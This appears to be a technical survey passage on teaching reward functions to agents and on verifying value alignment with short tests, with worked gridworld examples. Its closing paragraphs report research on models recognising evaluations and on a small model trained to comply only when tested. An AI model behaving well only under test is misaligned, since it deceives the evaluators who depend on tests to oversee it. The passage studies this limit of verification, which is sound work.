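A single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and a grid without lava is an extreme case. Trajectories there give no information about lava, so the learner can give it any weight, and a large enough error could send the agent through lava in another grid. Larian and colleagues prove the general result by moving w* in a direction that affects no comparison of trajectories in the first environment, but far enough to reverse a comparison in the second. The reversal affects behaviour only if it changes which trajectory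 is best, so an ambiguous reward doesn't always lead to a policy loss.

HSCOT's teacher can give demonstrations, say which of two trajectories is better, correct a trajectory, or stop one partway through. Without noise, each kind of feedback reduces to inequalities of the form w·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) ≥ 0, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the feature counts of the better and worse trajectories. A demonstration usually gives the learner more information than a comparison, because it gives one inequality for every alternative action in every state it visits, while a comparison gives only one in total. On a small test grid, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, and comparisons came close only at budgets of about 15 or more.

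With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward further than demonstrations do, because a teacher can use them to rank two bad trajectories. Demonstrations in the six-cell grid can show only that the penalty for grey is at least 2.539 times the penalty for white. A teacher could also compare two poor routes from the top right cell, one that bumps into the wall twice and then goes the long way round, and one that cuts through grey. Under the weights (−1, −4), their returns are −5.217 and −5.41, so the teacher prefers the first. The learner can then infer that the ratio is at least 3.786, which is what it needs for the larger three-by-three grid. However, comparisons in a grid without lava cannot reveal the penalty for lava.

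HSCOT starts with all the constraints that the training environments can produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints, until all of them are covered. It then picks individual pieces of feedback from those environments in the same greedy way.

This order prioritises using few environments over asking few queries. Suppose one environment provides four constraints, one per query, while two others each provide two of those constraints in a single query. HSCOT would choose the first environment and use four queries, although the other two environments would need only two queries in total. This makes sense if setting up an environment takes much more work than a query.

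Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 50 six-by-six grids and 50 layouts of LavaMiniGrid, a navigation task with lava. They held out 10 environments in each domain and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, picked feedback at random from the training environments and used the same number of queries. The table gives the average number of environments each method used:

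| Feedback | GridWorld: HSCOT | GridWorld: uniform | LavaMiniGrid: HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

In GridWorld, HSCOT's learner had zero policy loss in the held-out environments with every kind of feedback, while uniform teaching left a clear loss. In LavaMiniGrid, HSCOT's held-out loss was close to zero. Emergency stops look less reliable in the appendix, where a map of all 50 LavaMiniGrid layouts shows an average loss of 0.188 for emergency stops and zero for the other three kinds of feedback. HSCOT also covered every constraint in the training environments, which is expected because it is designed to continue until it does.

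The paper describes removing duplicate constraints but doesn't mention removing redundant ones. Each grid had its own randomly generated features, so few constraints would be identical across grids. Four or five grids could hardly cover the constraints from all 40 unless the experiments also removed redundant ones, as SCOT does.

Uniform teaching is a weak baseline because it chooses both the environments and the feedback at random. A method that picked environments at random and then selected feedback greedily would show how much the choice of environments contributes, but Larian and colleagues don't report one. Their teacher also never makes mistakes, and both domains are small and discrete. The held-out environments come from the same generator as the training ones, so the results don't show how well the learned reward would work in very different environments.

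## Can the same method test whether an agent is aligned?

SCOT assumes a learner that still has to be taught, but often the agent has already been trained and we need to check whether it learned the right thing. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues use the half-spaces behind SCOT to design a short test for such an agent. They compare it to a driving test. The human writes the test once and can give it to any agent, and ideally only aligned agents pass.

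### Testing compared with teaching

Let R be the human's reward and V*(s) the highest value attainable from state s under R. An agent with policy π′ is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where both values use the human's reward. Exact alignment means ε = 0. This is stricter than a small policy loss, which averages over starting states, because a single bad state is enough to violate it. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates below chosen limits. A false positive is a misaligned agent that passes, and a false negative is an aligned agent that fails.

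A teacher shows a situation and the right action, while a tester shows only the situation and checks the agent's answer. The tester also wants the same questions to work for every agent, whereas a teacher can tailor the examples to one learner. Testing is easier in one respect, because the tester only needs to find out whether the agent's reward belongs to an acceptable set, not what the reward is.

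### Why the BEC is the wrong set

The obvious test is whether the agent's weights lie in the BEC, the set of weights under which the human's policy is optimal. In the six-cell grid, the BEC contains the weights that satisfy 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 and −w0 ≥ 0. Suppose the human's weights are (−1, −5) and the agent's are (0, −1). The agent's weights satisfy both inequalities, the second with equality, so they lie in the BEC.

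This agent's weights give white cells a reward of 0, so walking to the terminal cell and wandering on white cells forever both have a return of 0, and both are optimal under those weights. If the agent starts in the top right cell and wanders this way, its return under the human's weights is −10, compared with −4.0951 for the human's route.

This is also a counterexample to Brown and Niekum's claim in the 2019 SCOT paper that any weights in the BEC give zero policy loss unless the reward is the same in every state. The weights (0, −1) reward white and grey cells differently, yet the loss here is about 5.9. The claim fails even under their assumption that a randomising optimal policy gives all optimal actions equal probability. An agent that chooses evenly among its tied actions eventually reaches the terminal cell, but its expected return from the top right is only about −8.78.

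If an agent's reward weights are in the BEC, the human's policy is one of the agent's optimal policies. Alignment requires all of the agent's optimal policies to be optimal for the human. The weights in the BEC that fail this requirement all lie on its boundary, so the difference matters little for a learner that picks weights well inside it. A tester can't assume the agent's weights are away from the boundary, because the agent may have learned its reward in any way.

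### The aligned reward polytope

Brown and colleagues therefore replace the BEC with the aligned reward polytope (ARP). The agent's weights w′ belong to it if

w′·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human, and every action b that is not. The feature counts μ still assume that the human's policy π* takes over after the first action. In the six-cell grid, the two inequalities become strict, and (0, −1) fails the second.

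This is enough because, if w′ is in the ARP, switching from π* for one step to an action the human considers suboptimal always lowers the return under w′. The policy π* is therefore optimal under w′, and its Q-values are the best attainable. Every action the human considers suboptimal is then strictly worse for the agent too, so an agent that maximises its reward will never take one.

The first step has a gap when the human is indifferent between actions, because the ARP doesn't compare those actions with each other. Suppose an agent can leave by exit A or enter a corridor that leads to exits B and C. The human values A at 1 and the other two at 0, and would toss a coin between B and C. The agent values A, B and C at 1, 5 and −5. If the agent followed the human's coin toss, the corridor would be worth 0 to it on average, which is less than A, so the agent's values satisfy the only inequality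 in the ARP. But the agent would actually enter the corridor and leave by B, which is worth 0 to the human. Requiring the agent to be indifferent wherever the human is would close this gap but make the test stricter.

The ARP can be too strict when the human has several optimal policies. Suppose the human values three exits at 1, 1 and 0, and the agent values them at 1, −1 and 0. The agent always takes the first exit, so it is aligned, but its weights fall outside the ARP because it ranks the second exit below the third. If the human has exactly one optimal action in every state, the ARP contains exactly the aligned weights.

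### What the tester asks

After computing the inequalities and removing the redundant ones, the tester can use the same list for every agent. The number of questions depends on what the agent can report. Here k is the number of features and d_max is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

| Question | Number needed | In the six-cell grid |
|---|---|---|
| What are your reward weights? | 1 | 1 |
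| What is your reward in this state? | At most k | 2 |
| What is the value of this state or action? | At most k(d_max + 1) | At most 4 |
| Which of these trajectories do you prefer? | Depends on the trajectories | 2 |

With reward samples, the tester recovers the weights by solving a system of linear equations. Asking for values instead takes more questions, because the tester must first calculate each reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next states from the value of an action.

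A tester can check the inequalities directly by asking the agent which of two trajectories it prefers. In the six-cell grid, the tester could ask whether the agent prefers the long route from the top right to the short one through grey, and whether it prefers the long route to the same route with a bump into the wall first. An agent with weights (0, −1) answers the first question correctly but is indifferent on the second, so it fails. If the test forced it to choose, it could pass by guessing.

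Brown and colleagues argue that a logarithmic number of random trajectory pairs is enough to represent the ARP accurately. The test is therefore approximate unless the chosen pairs imply all of the ARP's inequalities, as the two pairs in the grid do.

### Testing by watching actions

Many agents can't report rewards or preferences, and the tester can only see what they do. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can establish exact alignment in this case, because an agent that acts at random could give all the right answers by luck. In the six-cell grid, where each of the five non-terminal cells has one correct action out of four, a random agent would pass one round of questions about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that makes a mistake 1% of the time in every cell would pass about 95% of the time. More rounds lower these chances but never to zero. If the tester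 could read the action probabilities directly, checking every state in a finite MDP would show whether the agent is aligned.

Brown and colleagues propose three heuristics for choosing where to query an agent of this kind:

- The critical-states heuristic picks states where the best action is better than the average action by more than a threshold t.
- The SCOT heuristic generates SCOT's teaching trajectories, hides the actions, and asks the agent what it would do in each state along the way.
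- ARP-bb (for "black box") picks only the states that produced the non-redundant inequalities of the ARP.

In each case, the agent passes if all its answers are optimal under the human's reward. An exactly aligned agent always passes, so the only possible errors are false positives.

The heuristics differ visibly on an island gridworld, where the reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each water cell. An exact test needs only two preference questions. One checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells, and the other whether it prefers white cells to water. ARP-bb also uses just two questions, each about a single action. SCOT tests the agent along a whole trajectory that starts near the water, including several states that add nothing to the test. The critical-states test includes many redundant questions.

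SCOT's extra questions can still be useful. In the six-cell grid, ARP-bb may test the agent only at the top right cell. An agent with weights (1, 0) could pass by answering "down", just as those weights were consistent with a demonstration of that single action. SCOT's full trajectory also tests the bottom left cell, where the agent fails because it would never move up to finish.

Brown and colleagues also generated random grids of different sizes with different numbers of features, and tested 50 misaligned agents with random rewards. The tests that used reward weights or trajectory preferences identified all of them. SCOT was the most accurate of the three heuristics, with occasional false positives. It needed more questions than ARP-bb but fewer than the critical-states test, which got longer as the grid grew even when the reward was no more complex.

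The paper describes ARP-bb's accuracy inconsistently. One sentence describes it as having "higher accuracy" but more false positives than SCOT. If both comparisons are with SCOT, they can't both be true, because false positives were the only errors counted. Other passages describe SCOT as the most accurate. The misaligned agents may also have been fairly easy to detect, because an agent with a random reward is likely to make mistakes in many states. The results are weaker evidence of how well the tests detect an agent that is wrong in only one or two.

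### When the human can't write down the reward

All these tests require the human's reward. Brown and colleagues tried to build a test from preferences alone, in a driving simulator with continuous states and actions. An algorithm presented a simulated human with pairs of trajectories to choose between and used the choices to estimate the reward weights. The researchers then removed duplicate pairs, redundant pairs and those where the estimated difference in value was less than ε, and used the remaining pairs as the test. An agent passed if its preferences matched the human's.

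The best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions that the simulated human had answered. Accuracy improved little when the human answered more than 50. But "aligned" meant that an agent agreed with the simulated human on all the relevant questions in a pool of more than 1,000, so the result shows that a short questionnaire can predict the outcome of a much longer one, not how well either predicts the way an agent drives.

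In a pilot that used the authors' own real preferences, accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of agents chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The authors judged each agent's alignment by whether one of its optimal trajectories seemed reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified", since an agent could drive well on that trajectory and badly elsewhere.

An aligned agent can also fail questions of this kind, because they often compare two bad trajectories. Such comparisons help a teacher, as Larian and colleagues showed, but in a test they penalise an agent for disagreements that never affect its behaviour. For example, an agent with weights (−1, −3) acts perfectly in the six-cell grid when the human's weights are (−1, −5). But the agent would rather cut through grey than bump into the wall twice and then go round, while the human prefers the reverse.

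### Two environments for every environment

Passing a test in one environment doesn't guarantee alignment in another. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design the environments needs only two to verify ε-value alignment in every environment with the same states and reward. This result doesn't require the reward to be linear in features.

The tester first rescales the human's reward so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best state has reward 1. In every other state of both test environments, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. An agent with the human's reward should gamble only if α is higher than the reward of its current state.

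In one environment, the tester sets α slightly below the human's reward for each state, so the agent should always stay. In the other, α is slightly above it, so the agent should always gamble. If the agent does both, its own rescaled reward for every state must lie between the two values of α. Each α differs from the human's reward by ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.005, so a state with a reward of 0.6 gets gambles of 59.5% and 60.5%. Reward errors of this size can change the value of any policy by at most ε/2. The agent can overvalue its own policy and undervalue the best one by that much each, so its total loss is at most ε.

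For comparison, Brown and colleagues cite an earlier result that the number of such environments needed to learn another agent's reward to a given precision grows with the logarithm of the number of states. But each of the two "queries" in their test reveals a whole policy, so with 1,000 states the tester has to check 1,996 choices. The tester must also be able to send the agent from any state straight to the best or worst one, which is easy in a simulator but hardly possible with a real car.

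The theorem allows the discount factor γ to vary between environments, but the margin shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the tester has to set a maximum γ in advance. An agent that is indifferent between all states could also pass by luck.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The exact tests assume that the agent maximises a reward and that this reward is linear in features it shares with the human. Brown and colleagues call the assumption about features their biggest, but say that a neural network can supply the features and that robots can learn to detect when they are missing one and ask about it. They add that a test based on an approximate reward may still be useful, and see a hint of this in their pilot, though its 72% accuracy with such rough labels is weak support.

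They also point out that only the tester needs a linear reward to write questions about actions or preferences. The test can therefore be run on an agent without one, but passing it no longer guarantees alignment. An agent might share the human's weights for white and grey cells while also valuing a third kind. If no question includes that third kind, the agent answers every question correctly.

They suggest leaving out questions where the difference in value is small, so that an agent with minor flaws in its rationality can pass. They leave a fuller treatment of rationality to future work.

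Much of the later work takes other approaches. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) had a robot judge whether it had seen enough demonstrations by bounding how much worse its policy might be than the best one. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, discusses the driving-test idea but evaluates robots by other measures, such as how far their paths deviate from a human's. Larian and colleagues describe verification as the complement of their teaching problem. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) is more closely related and uses Bayesian IRL to infer and check a language model's objective.

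The evidence on whether current language models are rational is mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single utility ranking for each of seven models predicted 94.4% of their held-out choices on average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports few preference cycles in choices between investment portfolios, although the models' choices between two options could depend on which others were available. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested had inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, with fewer when models reason for longer.

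An exact test relies on a few answers to determine everything else the agent will do, so a ranking that predicts only most choices is not enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, so even consistent answers may predict actions poorly. And there is no agreed list of features in which both a person's values and a language model's objective are linear.

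Every version of the test also assumes that the agent behaves the same way when no one is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise an evaluation. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognises a test, no finite behavioural test can distinguish an aligned model from one that complies only when tested. More questions would not help, because the model would answer all of them under test conditions. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to comply only when tested, which shows that this behaviour is possible but not that it is common.

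Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.
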